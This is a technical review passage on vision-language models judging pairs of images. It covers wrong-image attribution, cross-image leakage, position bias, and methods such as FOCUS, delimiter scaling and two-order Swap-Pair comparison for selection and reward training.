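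A tester can tell these apart by splitting the judge's explanation into single statements and checking each one against both images. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes a way to do this for explanations about one image. One model turns the explanation into questions about visual details, and a second model, GPT-4o by default, checks each detail against the image. For a comparison, the tester could ask the checking model about each image in a separate request, so that it cannot mix the two up. The results for the two cars would look like this.

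| Judge's statement | Is the feature in the red car's picture? | Is it in the blue car's picture? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red car's front wheel is warped | Yes | No | Correct |
| The blue car's front wheel is warped | Yes | No | Wrong-image claim |
| The blue car has a cracked windscreen | No | No | Invented |
| The blue car is by the sea | Yes | Yes | Correct, but no help in choosing |
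| The red car's wheels are all round | No | Yes | Wrong-image claim, or an oversight |

The last row fits the definition, but the judge may have just missed the warp. When a judge denies a fault it has overlooked, and the other image lacks that fault, the denial looks like a description of the wrong image. Testers should therefore count reported faults and denied faults separately.

A reported fault can also match the other picture by coincidence. A judge that tends to report bad wheels on generated cars might report a warped wheel on the blue car whatever the other picture shows. To account for this, the tester can replace the damaged red car with an undamaged one and ask again. If the judge reports a warped wheel on the blue car in 12% of comparisons with the damaged red car and 4% with the undamaged one, the red car's damage accounts for the difference of 8 percentage points.

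Error rates are hard to interpret if they don't separate objects credited to the wrong image from objects that are in neither. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) showed models two scenes and a list of objects and asked which objects were in both. The models recognised objects well in single images, but 53% of the time they named at least one object that the scenes did not share. Some of these objects were in only one scene, so the model had wrongly credited them to the other, and some may have been in neither. The published rate combines both kinds of error.

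### What happens when a second image is added

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the effect of a second image directly. They took 500 pairs from VisMin, a collection of pictures that differ in one small detail, and asked models to choose a caption for a target image. The options were the right caption, the other image's caption and a combination of both. If the target showed yellow tulips and the other image red roses, the combined caption would be "yellow tulips and red roses".

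When Qwen2.5-VL-3B was given only the target image, it favoured the correct caption. When it was given both images, the probabilities of all three captions centred near one third, or chance level. In one example, replacing a second image of blue irises with one of sunflowers changed the model's answer from tulips and irises to tulips and sunflowers. The extra flowers in its answer therefore came from the second image, not from a general expectation about bouquets.

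The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B also chose the merged caption more often when it saw both images. Qwen3-VL-8B chose it less often, but its accuracy still fell from 85.30% to 76.66%. If it always chose one of the three options, the share of answers that chose the other image's caption must have risen by more than the 8.64-point drop in accuracy.

A model could credit one image with what is in the other for two reasons. It may perceive the other image's features in the target image, or it may lose track of which image the question is about and correctly describe the wrong one. A caption that merges the two images is also ambiguous, because it accurately describes them taken together. When a model acts as a judge, all of these mistakes would make its explanation attribute features to the wrong image, but clearer labels could help only if the model had lost track of which image was which.

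Measurements inside the models don't settle whether the contents of different images mix. Park and colleagues compared the vectors of different images after the language model had processed them. In Qwen3-VL-8B, their average similarity rose from 0.340 to 0.366 when the model processed the images together, as one would expect if their contents had mixed. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it hardly changed (0.336 and 0.335), although that model also became less accurate when it processed the images together.

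Newer evidence confirms that extra images make models perform worse, but it does not show that they do so by causing wrong-image claims. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LIVE*, gave 11 models four images and asked yes/no questions about one of them, then removed two of the other images and asked again. The models' F1 score, which falls both when a model reports something absent and when it misses something present, rose by 0.027 on average. It improved for 10 of the 11 models when the images were alike and for 9 when they were not. GPT-4o did slightly worse with fewer images in both cases.

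Qiao and colleagues did not sort the errors by source, and many were misses. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an accuracy of 71.6% but an F1 of only 0.567 on questions about objects in unlike images. Since there were equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, these scores mean that most of its errors were "no" answers about objects that were there.

### Covering the other image with noise

Park and colleagues' remedy, FOCUS, lets the model see one image clearly at a time while keeping every image in its place. For two images it works as follows:

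1. Make three versions of the request. In the first, random noise covers the second image. In the second, noise covers the first image, and in the third it covers both.
2. Run the model on each version and record its logits, the raw scores for every possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities. Call them ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ_noise.
3. Subtract a fraction α of the noise-only logits from each of the other two, and add the results: ℓ_final = (ℓ₁ − α·ℓ_noise) + (ℓ₂ − α·ℓ_noise).
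4. Choose the next token from ℓ_final.

A second setting, λ, controls the strength of the noise applied to an image. Each covered pixel becomes (1 − λ) times its old value plus λ times a random value, so at λ = 1 only the random value remains. The researchers chose both settings for each model and benchmark using validation questions.

The Image score is the measure closest to judging. The model sees two images and a caption and picks the image that matches, then does the same with the other image's caption. It earns a point only if both choices are right. The table shows this score on VisMin without and with FOCUS.

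| Model | Pairs that differ in an object or attribute | Pairs that differ in a spatial relation or count |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 29.96 → 74.33 | 6.84 → 26.77 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.99 → 64.14 | 44.42 → 57.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 90.68 → 92.06 | 49.62 → 58.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.24 → 93.50 | 56.65 → 59.13 |

FOCUS can still help a fairly large model when the pairs are hard. On Winoground, a benchmark whose paired captions use the same words in a different order, it raised the score from 39.75 to 58.50 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 54.75 to 70.50 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

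Less leakage may not explain all of these gains. On Winoground, InternVL3-2B rose from 6.25 to 27.25. Guessing would score 25, so confusion between the images does not by itself explain a score as low as 6.25. A model that names the same slot for both captions gets one right and one wrong, which scores zero. Much of this model's improvement, both on Winoground and in the top right cell of the table, could come from losing a slot preference and guessing evenly instead.

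The subtraction in step 3 could have that effect. If the slot preference b from the additive model is present in all three sets of logits, the first two sets add 2b to the sum and the subtraction removes 2αb, leaving 2(1 − α)b. For InternVL3-2B on Winoground, the researchers set α to 0.6, which would remove 60% of such a preference.

Park and colleagues argue that leakage and position bias are separate problems because SoFA, which is meant to reduce position bias by partly opening the blocked attention between images, did not consistently help. On MIRB, a benchmark of questions about several images, it lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy from 48.02% to 42.87%. But they set SoFA's σ parameter to 0.5 instead of tuning it, and opening more attention between images might reduce position bias while increasing leakage.

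Separating the images completely doesn't solve the problem when a question requires comparing them. When the researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer MIRB questions for each image alone and then combine its written answers, accuracy dropped from 50.53% to 38.18%. With FOCUS, it was 52.30%. But at λ = 1, the value chosen for five of the six models in the main Winoground test, FOCUS also never gives the model both images at once. It adds up separate results for each image, so a judge using it may struggle with close pairs, as a judge that scores each image alone does.

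### The markers between images

To keep images apart, most models mark the beginning and end of each one with delimiter tokens. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding Through Delimiter Token Scaling* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes several of the FOCUS researchers, examines what these tokens do.

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the tokens of each image attend strongly to that image's own delimiter and hardly at all to the others. What a token takes in through attention has two parts:

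attention output = (contributions from delimiters) + (contributions from all other tokens).

Every token in an image gives a large weight to the same delimiter, so they all receive nearly the same extra vector, which acts as a tag for that image. For tokens in the third image of one example, the third delimiter contributed about 15 times as much as the second and 30 times as much as the first. Removing the delimiters lowered the model's accuracy on Mantis-Eval, another benchmark with several images per question, from 59.91% to 53.46%. Other special tokens did not work as substitutes.

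The separation is only partial because the delimiter tag does not block attention to other images. A token's attention weights add up to one, so a large weight on the tag leaves less for other images, but not zero. In one of the paper's examples, the first image showed polar bears and the second showed camels, but the model gave the two animals in reverse order.

Lee and colleagues strengthened the tag by multiplying the delimiters' vectors by a number greater than one in a few early layers. This drew more attention to the delimiters and halved the third image's attention to the earlier two. Attention within the third image hardly changed, and attention from the text to the images fell by about 10%. Scaling in the first four of 36 layers raised accuracy on Mantis-Eval to 63.13%, but scaling in layers 22 to 25 lowered it to 54.84%.

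The method needs no training and adds no measurable running time, but its gains are small. The rise from 59.91% to 63.13% on Mantis-Eval is seven more right answers out of 217. The largest gain across four benchmarks was about five points, for the same 3B model. QBench2, the closest of the four to judging, includes comparisons of the visual quality of two images. No model gained more than 0.7 points there, and InternVL3-1B lost 0.6.

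The two groups' results for FOCUS also disagree. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Mantis-Eval, Park and colleagues report a rise from 55.30% to 58.99%, while Lee and colleagues report a fall from 59.91% to 58.53%. Most of the disagreement comes from the unmodified model's scores, which differ by ten questions, compared with one question for the scores with FOCUS. Park and colleagues warn that such baselines depend on the prompt and generation settings. A gain of a few points on this benchmark is no larger than the effect of those choices.

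Customers of closed models can't use delimiter scaling or SoFA. They also can't use FOCUS if the service doesn't return the logits of every candidate token.

### Similar objects in one picture

When a developer joins the candidates into one picture, no delimiter separates the two halves, and the judge has to keep apart two cars in a single image. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, studied this kind of problem with 524 pictures that contain rows of three to six similar objects, such as cars or cups. The questions are about details such as the colour of the leftmost car or whether the middle car is red.

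They sorted wrong answers much as the table of statements above does. A misbinding gives the colour or position of another object in the row, and an out-of-set answer fits none of them. The table shows each as a share of all 9,580 questions. (Recognition failures and unreadable answers are not shown.)

| Model | Correct | Misbinding | Out-of-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
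| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 7.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 7.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% | 6.9% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 7.5% |

The out-of-set rate is similar for all seven models, while the misbinding rate varies almost sixfold. Misbinding averages 19.84% for the five open models and 7.55% for the two commercial ones.

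About 81% of the misbindings came from an object next to the correct one, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that neighbours compete. But most rows have only three objects, so a model that picked a wrong object at random would pick a neighbour about 60% of the time. Neighbours do seem to interfere more than distant objects, but the effect is smaller than the 81% figure implies.

Some apparent misbindings are also coincidences. On a subset of 4,261 questions, the researchers cropped the picture to the object in question, with a narrow margin, and asked only about that object. LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate fell from 34.33% to 15.21%, so the other objects had caused many of its errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate rose from 7.16% to 8.97%. A model is unlikely to take a colour from a neighbour that is mostly out of view, so many of the remaining cases are probably ordinary colour mistakes that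 happen to match a neighbour.

The researchers also asked the open models to list every object with its colour before answering. InternVL3-8B's misbinding rate dropped from 14.0% to 9.7%, but the longer instructions reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model, from 54.4% to 31.8%.

### How often judges make this error

No published study appears to count how often judges comparing two images make wrong-image claims in their explanations. The misbinding rates above are a poor substitute because they come from questions about colour and position in crowded rows. A judge selects which details to mention and can misattribute them to only one other candidate.

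Studies of judges usually measure the verdict, not whether the judge credits one image with what is in the other. Asaria and colleagues report how often reversing the order of the images changes the winner, but don't check what the judge says about each image. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) train a judge to write separate observations about the two candidates, which would make it easy to count the observations that belong to the other candidate. They report the judge's accuracy and consistency, but not this count.

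In the closest existing study, *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 3,000 pairs of pictures by recolouring, removing or moving objects, and asked 12 models to explain the differences. GLM-4.5V, the best open model on these tests, detected a difference 92.5% of the time, but its explanations scored 58.3 out of 100 for agreement with the images.

Lv and colleagues also grade whether a model names the right kind of object and the right kind of change, but they have no separate category for naming the wrong image. A model that correctly reports a missing cup, but says it is missing from the picture that still contains it, could get full marks on both measures. Because the researchers made the edits themselves, they know which picture contains each feature, so someone could re-sort the explanations to count how often models name the wrong image.

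## Does asking in both orders solve the problem?

Asking in both orders can make a verdict independent of the order of the images, but it can't guarantee that the verdict is right. The result also depends heavily on how a developer combines two answers that disagree.

In the invented comparison of two cars, the log-odds of choosing the first slot are 1.5 when the blue car comes first and 0.5 when the red car does. Both are positive, so a judge that always gives its more probable answer picks whichever car comes first. Four common methods of handling these answers give different results.

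| Method | Requests | Result for the two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once, in a random order | 1 | Blue half the time, red half the time |
| Ask in both orders, keep a winner only if the answers agree | 2 | No result |
| Ask in both orders, count votes | 2 | A tie, one vote each |
| Ask in both orders, sum the log-odds for one car | 2 | Blue wins by 1.0 |

Only the sum uses how strongly the judge favours each answer. The log-odds for the blue car are 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. In the additive model, with m for the preference based on the images and b for the slot preference,

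two-order margin = (m + b) + (m − b) = 2m = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0.

Asking in both orders cancels the slot preference if that preference is the same in both orders of a given pair, even though it can differ from one pair to the next. PriDe subtracts a single average preference from every pair, so it works best when the preference is similar across pairs.

### What each method is good for

Randomizing the order requires no extra comparisons and suits rankings of image generators, because neither generator gets the favored position more often on average. But it also makes the generators look more alike than they are. Suppose the model chooses by position alone in 40% of comparisons, and one generator wins 80% of the rest. That generator will win 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% overall.

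Keeping a pair only when the same image wins in both orders suits training data, where a wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. Asaria and colleagues used this rule to collect preferences between 3D furniture models. When both candidates were samples from the same generator, the judge changed its verdict on 15 of 16 pairs after the order was swapped, so the rule discarded almost all of them. The researchers conclude that the candidates were too similar to compare. That is plausible, but a judge answering at random would have changed only about half of its verdicts, so this judge must also have strongly preferred one position. The researchers then compared normal samples with deliberately poor ones, made in 2 steps instead of 25, and the judge preferred the normal samples 89% of the time.

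A ranking based only on pairs with the same winner in both orders leaves out most of the close pairs. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, therefore reports pairs without a stable winner separately. It also counts each pair as one observation, since counting the two orders separately would double the apparent sample size.

The choice of method also affects how accurate a judge appears. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) reports accuracy in one random order and "pair accuracy", which requires the right answer in both orders. On the 729 MJ-Bench pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 65.8% in one random order and at most 45.1% on pair accuracy.

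Summing log-odds requires the judge's probabilities, which some closed models don't provide. A rough substitute is to ask for graded verdicts. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores them from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better") and uses the additive model's formulas to calculate m and b from the scores in the two orders. The limits of the scale can distort the result. If m is 1 and b is 2, the two scores should be 3 and 1, but the first can't exceed 2, so the calculation gives an m of 0.5 instead of 1.

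### How much the sum improves accuracy

Chang and colleagues compared the two-order margin with a single request in a random order on the MJ-Bench pairs. The position gap is the difference in accuracy between the two orders.

| Judge | Position gap (points) | One random order | Two-order margin | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 43.1 | 64.8% | 70.5% | +5.7 (3.4 to 8.2) |
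| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.5 | 65.8% | 70.1% | +4.3 (1.9 to 6.6) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 33.5 | 66.4% | 69.4% | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.1) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 21.4 | 67.9% | 70.2% | +2.3 (0.3 to 4.3) |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 7.4 | 64.7% | 64.5% | None |

The margin helped more when the position gap was larger. The gains were still modest, even though Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy changed by more than 40 points with the order of the images. Choosing the order at random already balances the good and bad slots, so the margin can improve on it only for pairs where the two orders disagree.

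Counting votes from both orders would not have improved accuracy over asking once in a random order. If a judge is right in both orders on a share R of pairs and its flip rate is f, both methods are right on R + f/2 of pairs on average, with tied votes broken by a coin toss. The second request shows which verdicts depend on the order, but settling them requires the log-odds.

On pairs where the judge's answer flips with the order, even the log-odds identify the correct image only a little better than chance. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracies imply that its log-odds margin was right on between 56% and 60% of these pairs. The judge apparently had little useful information to recover on most of them.

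### Choosing the best of several images

Showing all the candidates in one request takes little compute, but the winner can then depend on which other candidates are included, as well as on their order. Chang and colleagues gave each judge three good images plus a fourth that the judge considered worse than the best two, and tried up to fifty different fourth images per set. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the winner depended on which fourth image they added in 40.1% of sets, compared with 9.0% when they added near-identical copies of one worse image. Averaging over four rotated orders reduced this difference from 31.1 percentage points to 26.3.

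Their method, Swap-Pair, never shows the judge more than two images at once. It chooses a winner in four steps:

1. Ask about every pair in both orders and calculate the two-order margin. A positive margin counts as a win.
2. Remove every image that another image "covers", and repeat until none remain. One image covers another if it beats that image and everything that image beats.
3. Choose the remaining image with the most wins, counting a tie as half a win.
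4. If several images have equally many wins, add up each one's margins against the others in the tie and choose the highest total. If that is also equal, choose the image in the lowest slot.

The second step matters when the judge's preferences form a circle. Suppose A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 3. Each has one win, and their total margins are −2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C, so B wins. Now add D, which beats C but loses to A and B. If D were counted, A and B would tie with two wins each, and the winner would change from B to A because A beats B. Swap-Pair removes D first, because B beats both D and the only image D beats, so B still wins.

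Such circles are rare. In 95.7% of the 256 groups of eight images that Chang and colleagues used to test selection, one image beat all the others, so every sensible way of counting wins would choose it.

The researchers measured the quality of the choices with HPSv2.1, a separate model trained to predict which images people prefer. A score of 100% means always choosing the image HPSv2.1 scored highest, and 0% means doing no better than a random choice. They also tested sets of nine images that people had rated. Qwen3-VL-8B was the judge in both tests.

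| Method | Requests for eight images | Share of possible gain, HPSv2.1 | Share of possible gain, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each image alone | 8 | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| Show all images in one request | 1 | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| Show all images, average over rotated orders | 8 | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Compare pairs in one order | 28 | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Compare pairs in both orders, count votes | 56 | 56.1% | 35.1% |
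| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Swap-Pair outperforms voting on the same 56 answers because it uses their log-odds, which voting discards. The lead is clear on HPSv2.1 but not on human ratings, where it is 2.9 points with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 6.2. Removing covered images contributes little to these scores. Choosing the image with the most wins, without this removal or the tie-break by margins, would have recovered 62.7% of the possible gain on HPSv2.1.

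Of the methods that work well, showing all the images together and averaging over rotated orders takes the fewest requests. It did about as well with eight requests as votes did with 56, but its winner depended more on image order. Reordering the eight images changed the winner in 25.0% of groups, compared with 15.6% for votes and none for Swap-Pair.

### The number of requests

Comparing every pair of N images in both orders takes N(N − 1) requests, which is 12 for four images, 56 for eight and 240 for sixteen. Chang and colleagues found that comparing eight images this way took 4.93 seconds with Qwen3-VL-8B, while a single request showing all eight took 0.22 seconds.

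Stopping early cuts these requests by more than half, to 24.3 on average, without changing the choice. The procedure first shows the model all eight images in a single request, then compares the winner with each of the other seven in both orders. If the winner beats them all, no other image can win, so the procedure stops. If it loses to any of them, the image that beat it by the most takes its place.

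For a single pair, evidence from text judges suggests that asking again in the reverse order only when the candidates look alike won't work well. Zarei and colleagues measured the similarity of summaries on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Pairs on which the judge chose the same slot in both orders averaged 0.876, only slightly above the 0.868 average for pairs with a stable winner.

The judge's log-odds may be a better guide to whether a second request is needed. If its slot preference is never stronger than 1.0, a first answer with log-odds of 1.5 shows which image the two-order margin will favour, because m must be at least 0.5 in the same direction. The second answer could still name the other image, as it does for the two cars, but it wouldn't change the sign of the margin. An answer with log-odds of 0.5 needs a second request. The studies discussed here didn't test this shortcut,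 and it requires knowing the largest slot preference across pairs, not only the average.

### Using both orders to train a generator

Chang and colleagues also trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with rewards from Qwen3-VL-8B. For each prompt, the generator produced eight images, and each image's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Calculating these rewards requires the result of every comparison, so early stopping can't help.

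When the judge saw each pair in only one order, with the earlier image first, the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last. With Swap-Pair, the average reward was 0.50 at every position.

After 200 training steps, HPSv2.1 scored the new generator's image higher than the original's on 62.6% of prompts with one-order rewards, 63.2% with two-order votes and 66.4% with Swap-Pair. After 600 steps, the figures were 68.1%, 69.9% and 74.3%. Swap-Pair's lead over one-order rewards is statistically clear after both 200 and 600 steps, but its lead over two-order votes is not. Even with 24 training runs of each method at 200 steps, the lead over votes was 2.6 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 5.6.

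Human raters also favoured Swap-Pair's generator. Five raters compared images for 300 prompts and preferred it to the generator trained with one-order rewards in 54.6% of judgements, counting ties as half. They preferred it to the generator trained with votes in 53.1%, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes 50%.

Slot preference seems to be less harmful in training than in selection. When a judge chooses one image, favouring the first slot directly makes it choose early images. In training, an image's place in the group is unrelated to its content, so the preference adds noise to the reward without consistently favouring one kind of image. Chang and colleagues say this explanation fits their results but don't claim to have shown it.

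In training, the extra requests also lengthened each step by only about a third, from 61.5 seconds with one-order pairs to 81.2 seconds with both orders, because generating the images and updating the model took 41.8 seconds either way. With a judge from the UnifiedReward family, the benefit was smaller and uncertain. Using both orders raised the share of prompts won from 58.5% to 60.7%, and the interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to 7.9 points.

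### Using agreement as a filter

Seo also used the three rotated orders to decide when to trust a judge. The gain from a judge's choice is the human rating of the chosen image minus the average rating of its set, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the highest-rated image would give a gain of 0.199.

| Judge and rule | Prompts kept | Gain on kept prompts | Gain on rejected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
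| Qwen3-VL-4B, one order | 100% | 0.039 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, vote over three orders | 100% | 0.065 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, all three orders agree | 40.3% | 0.141 | −0.030 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, agrees with SmolVLM2 | 19.7% | −0.060 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, agrees with CLIP | 49.0% | 0.099 | −0.018 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one order | 100% | 0.097 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, all three orders agree | 57.0% | 0.118 | 0.068 |

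Checking whether the 4B judge makes the same choice in both orders separates its good choices from its bad ones. On prompts where its choice changed, it did worse than a random pick. Images differed slightly more in quality on the prompts where its choice stayed the same, so those weren't simply prompts where any choice would do.

The filter doesn't improve any choice, though, and the other 59.7% of prompts still need an image. If users got a random image for those, the average gain over all prompts would be 0.057, less than voting achieves. A looser rule, which requires two of the three orders to agree, kept 80.7% of prompts, with a gain of 0.094 on those. With a random pick for the rest, the average gain would be about 0.076, more than voting alone achieves. When all three orders disagreed, Seo's voting rule chose the tied image that came first by identifier, and the figures imply that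 this was worse than choosing at random.

For the 8B judge, the same filter mostly discards good decisions. The judge's choices on the rejected prompts still had a gain of 0.068, about the same as the 4B judge's gain from voting. A choice can change with the order because both images are good and the judge rates them about equally. A developer who replaces one judge with another therefore needs to recheck the filter, including on the prompts it rejects.

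Agreement between judges helps only if they make different mistakes. SmolVLM2 also favours early slots, and Seo compared the two judges' choices in the same order, so they could agree because of that shared preference. On the prompts where they agreed, the 4B judge did worse than random. CLIP scores how well each image matches the prompt, one image at a time, so it can't have a slot preference. Agreement with CLIP worked much like agreement across orders. But CLIP's choices had a gain of 0.069 on all prompts, so a developer might do better to replace the 4B judge with CLIP than to use CLIP as a check on it.

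### What a second order can't fix

The two-order margin removes a slot preference only if the preference has the same strength in both orders. Suppose the preference adds 0.4 to the log-odds for the first slot when the blue car comes first and 1.6 when the red car does. With m still at 0.5, those log-odds are 0.9 and 1.1, so the margin for the blue car is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. The red car wins even though the judge prefers what it sees in the blue one, and this error can't be detected from the two answers alone.

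Averaging also can't supply information that the judge never extracted from the images. Seo's weakest judge, SmolVLM2, had a gain of −0.073 with one order and −0.056 with a vote over three, so its choices were still worse than random. On MJ-Bench, four of the five judges tested by Chang and colleagues ended up within about a point of 70%, although their position gaps ranged from 21 to 43 points. The remaining errors and disagreements have another source.

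None of the methods in this section removes a consistent left-right swap. If the judge attributes the red car's warped wheel to the blue car in both orders, m becomes −0.5 and the red car wins by 1.0, the same margin by which the blue car won before. An agreement filter would also have kept Qwen3.5-Plus's stable verdicts on edited pictures, though most of those verdicts went against people's preferences.

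## Does it help to make the model describe and check each image first?

If a judge model attributes the red car's warped wheel to the blue car in both orders, correcting the error requires better perception of the images or different reasoning about them. A developer can supply clearer images, or have the model describe each image and check its descriptions before it gives a verdict.

### Clearer pictures for judging 3D models

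Asaria and colleagues took the first route in *Judging to Improve*. Their generator, TRELLIS, turns one photograph of a piece of furniture into a 3D model, and the judge compares two models made from the same photograph. Their protocol has four parts:

1. Combine four views of each 3D model into a single picture, so that the judge compares only two pictures.
2. Ask in both orders, and keep the verdict only if the same model wins twice.
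3. Use one judge (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) to choose training examples and another (InternVL3-8B) to measure the result.
4. Check the second judge on pairs with a known answer.

The rule about order comes from a companion study, *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026), which compared the output of two generators, along with deliberately damaged copies, for 60 objects. About 26% of verdicts changed when the order changed. The two judges agreed on 83% of 120 pairs, compared with 51% expected by chance. In one example, removing order-dependent verdicts raised an estimate of agreement from 33% to 71%. Any such filter would produce some of that rise, because it removes the closest pairs.

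The four views matter because the first pictures hid defects. The researchers first used Gaussian splats, which draw an object as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can make a broken surface look clean. The judge split its verdicts almost evenly, even when one 3D model had an obvious defect. The researchers then switched to normal maps, in which colour shows the direction each part of a surface faces. These made holes and missing parts easy to see, and the judge could tell the 3D models apart.

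The checks on the judge were less conclusive. When one model came from a clean photograph and the other from a degraded one, the judge reportedly preferred the model from the clean photograph 83% to 100% of the time. But the results by level of damage include a figure outside that range, 50% for medium damage. The judge also showed no preference between two samples from the same generator, where enough verdicts survived to tell. That check can't reveal a preference for one slot, because every verdict that depended on order had already been discarded.

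The researchers then used the protocol to test six ways of fine-tuning TRELLIS on eight new objects. The best version won 50% of its comparisons with the original, and only when the input photographs were severely degraded. They call this parity, but they attribute other versions' 0% scores to the judge's verdicts flipping, which suggests that a flipped verdict counted as a failure to win. If so, 50% means four wins, and the other four comparisons were an unknown mix of losses and flips.

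Neither study compared the judges with people. The protocol has no step in which the judge describes what it sees, and the researchers didn't test for left-right errors. The protocol's results are evidence that better pictures can help a judge notice defects, but not that the judge attributes them to the right candidate.

### From observations to scores

Kumar and colleagues used the second approach. Their judge, MJ1, writes its reasons in five stages, with separate fields for candidates A and B. The table applies the stages to the two cars. In the last column, the judge makes one mistake at the start by recording the warped wheel under the wrong car.

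| Stage | Correct observations | Wheel recorded under the wrong car |
|---|---|---|
| Observations: describe each image | A: red car by the sea, front wheel warped. B: blue car by the sea, wheels round. | A: red car by the sea, wheels round. B: blue car by the sea, front wheel warped. |
| Claims: list what each candidate asserts | A and B: an undamaged car, parked by the sea. | The same. |
| Verification: compare claims with observations | A: "undamaged" is false. B: everything is true. | A: everything is true. B: "undamaged" is false. |
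| Criteria: compare the candidates on each one | Equal on matching the prompt, B better on visual quality. | Equal on matching the prompt, A better on visual quality. |
| Scores: 1 to 10, no ties | A 5, B 8 | A 8, B 5 |

The claims stage suits written answers better than pictures. A picture doesn't state anything, so the claims here are what each picture would have to show to satisfy the request.

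The third stage is weaker than the word "verification" implies, because the judge can compare the claims with its own observations without looking at the pictures again. In the last column, every step follows from the one before, but the judge still picks the wrong car.

Kumar and colleagues tried this prompt on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B without training the model. They used 500 samples from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences. Accuracy was 66.2% on image editing and 55.1% on multimodal reasoning, up from 62.4% and 53.4% with a prompt that only asked the model to reason and choose.

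These gains are 19 more right answers in the first test and eight or nine in the second. The first gain would be statistically clear only if one prompt was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 94 of the 500 samples. The second would require fewer than about 19 such samples, which is unlikely. The baseline is also unstable. The paper lists scores of 59.5% for editing and 57.3% for reasoning for the same untrained model on all 1,000 samples of each part, so the 55.1% scored with the chain is lower than one published score for the model without it.

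Even if the gain on editing is real, the description may not have caused it. The new prompt also gave the judge a list of criteria and asked for scores, and the researchers didn't test these changes separately. They also didn't run the untrained comparison on pictures generated from a text prompt, which is the task closest to the two cars.

The researchers don't report the model's slot preference before and after adding the chain, but there is a hint from training that the chain doesn't remove it. Until they added a reward for consistency across orders, the model chose A about twice as often as B, although the right answers were balanced. By then it had apparently already learned to write its reasons in the five stages.

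### Do the verdicts depend on the images?

To test whether the untrained judge used the images at all, Kumar and colleagues also gave it the correct images, images from other samples, or a blank grey square. They measured accuracy and a form of consistency across orders. For consistency, they swapped the candidates, swapped the labels A and B in the judge's notes, and had the judge redo only the last two stages. A consistent judge would then prefer the other label.

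Consistency was highest with the correct images, lower with the blank square and lowest with the shuffled images. Accuracy was close to chance in the last two cases. Kumar and colleagues suggest that with a blank square, the judge invents observations that may happen to fit the claims, while with a shuffled image, it accurately describes the wrong scene and so contradicts the claims.

This is good evidence that the images affect the verdict, but it doesn't show that the judge avoids mixing up the two images. The shuffled images came from other samples, so the test never gave A's image to B. The consistency measure would also fail to detect the error in the last column of the table, because when the researchers swap the labels, the false note about the blue car moves with the blue car, and the judge consistently prefers the red one.

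Tests that change the image can also wrongly suggest that a judge ignores images. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) edited pictures so that a false statement in a written argument became true. They counted how often the judge's verdict changed, then subtracted how often it changed when they only re-encoded the picture. A low score can mean that the judge ignores images or that it failed to notice the edit.

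They therefore added a second test, in which the judge sees the original picture and must score a correct argument above one with a false visual detail. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision passed the second test every time but scored zero on the first. A high score on the first test doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a judge that always gave the opposite of the right verdict would get full marks.

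An image from another sample is easy to notice, so this problem probably didn't affect the MJ1 test much. It would matter more in a test that repaired one warped wheel and checked whether the verdict changed.

MJ1 has the judge describe the images first because this should capture details while its attention to them is high. The argument is that a judge that writes a long analysis gives its scores at the end, when it attends least to the images. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found such a decline in eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 families. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell, while attention to the model's own text grew.

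Declining attention isn't necessarily harmful. Sammani and Deligiannis also deleted all the image tokens partway through the answer, which removed up to 59% of the tokens in the prompt but reduced accuracy only slightly, presumably because the models had already extracted the relevant information. But *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that showing the image again at intervals, or prompting the model to look back at it, sharply raised attention to the image and improved the model's reasoning.

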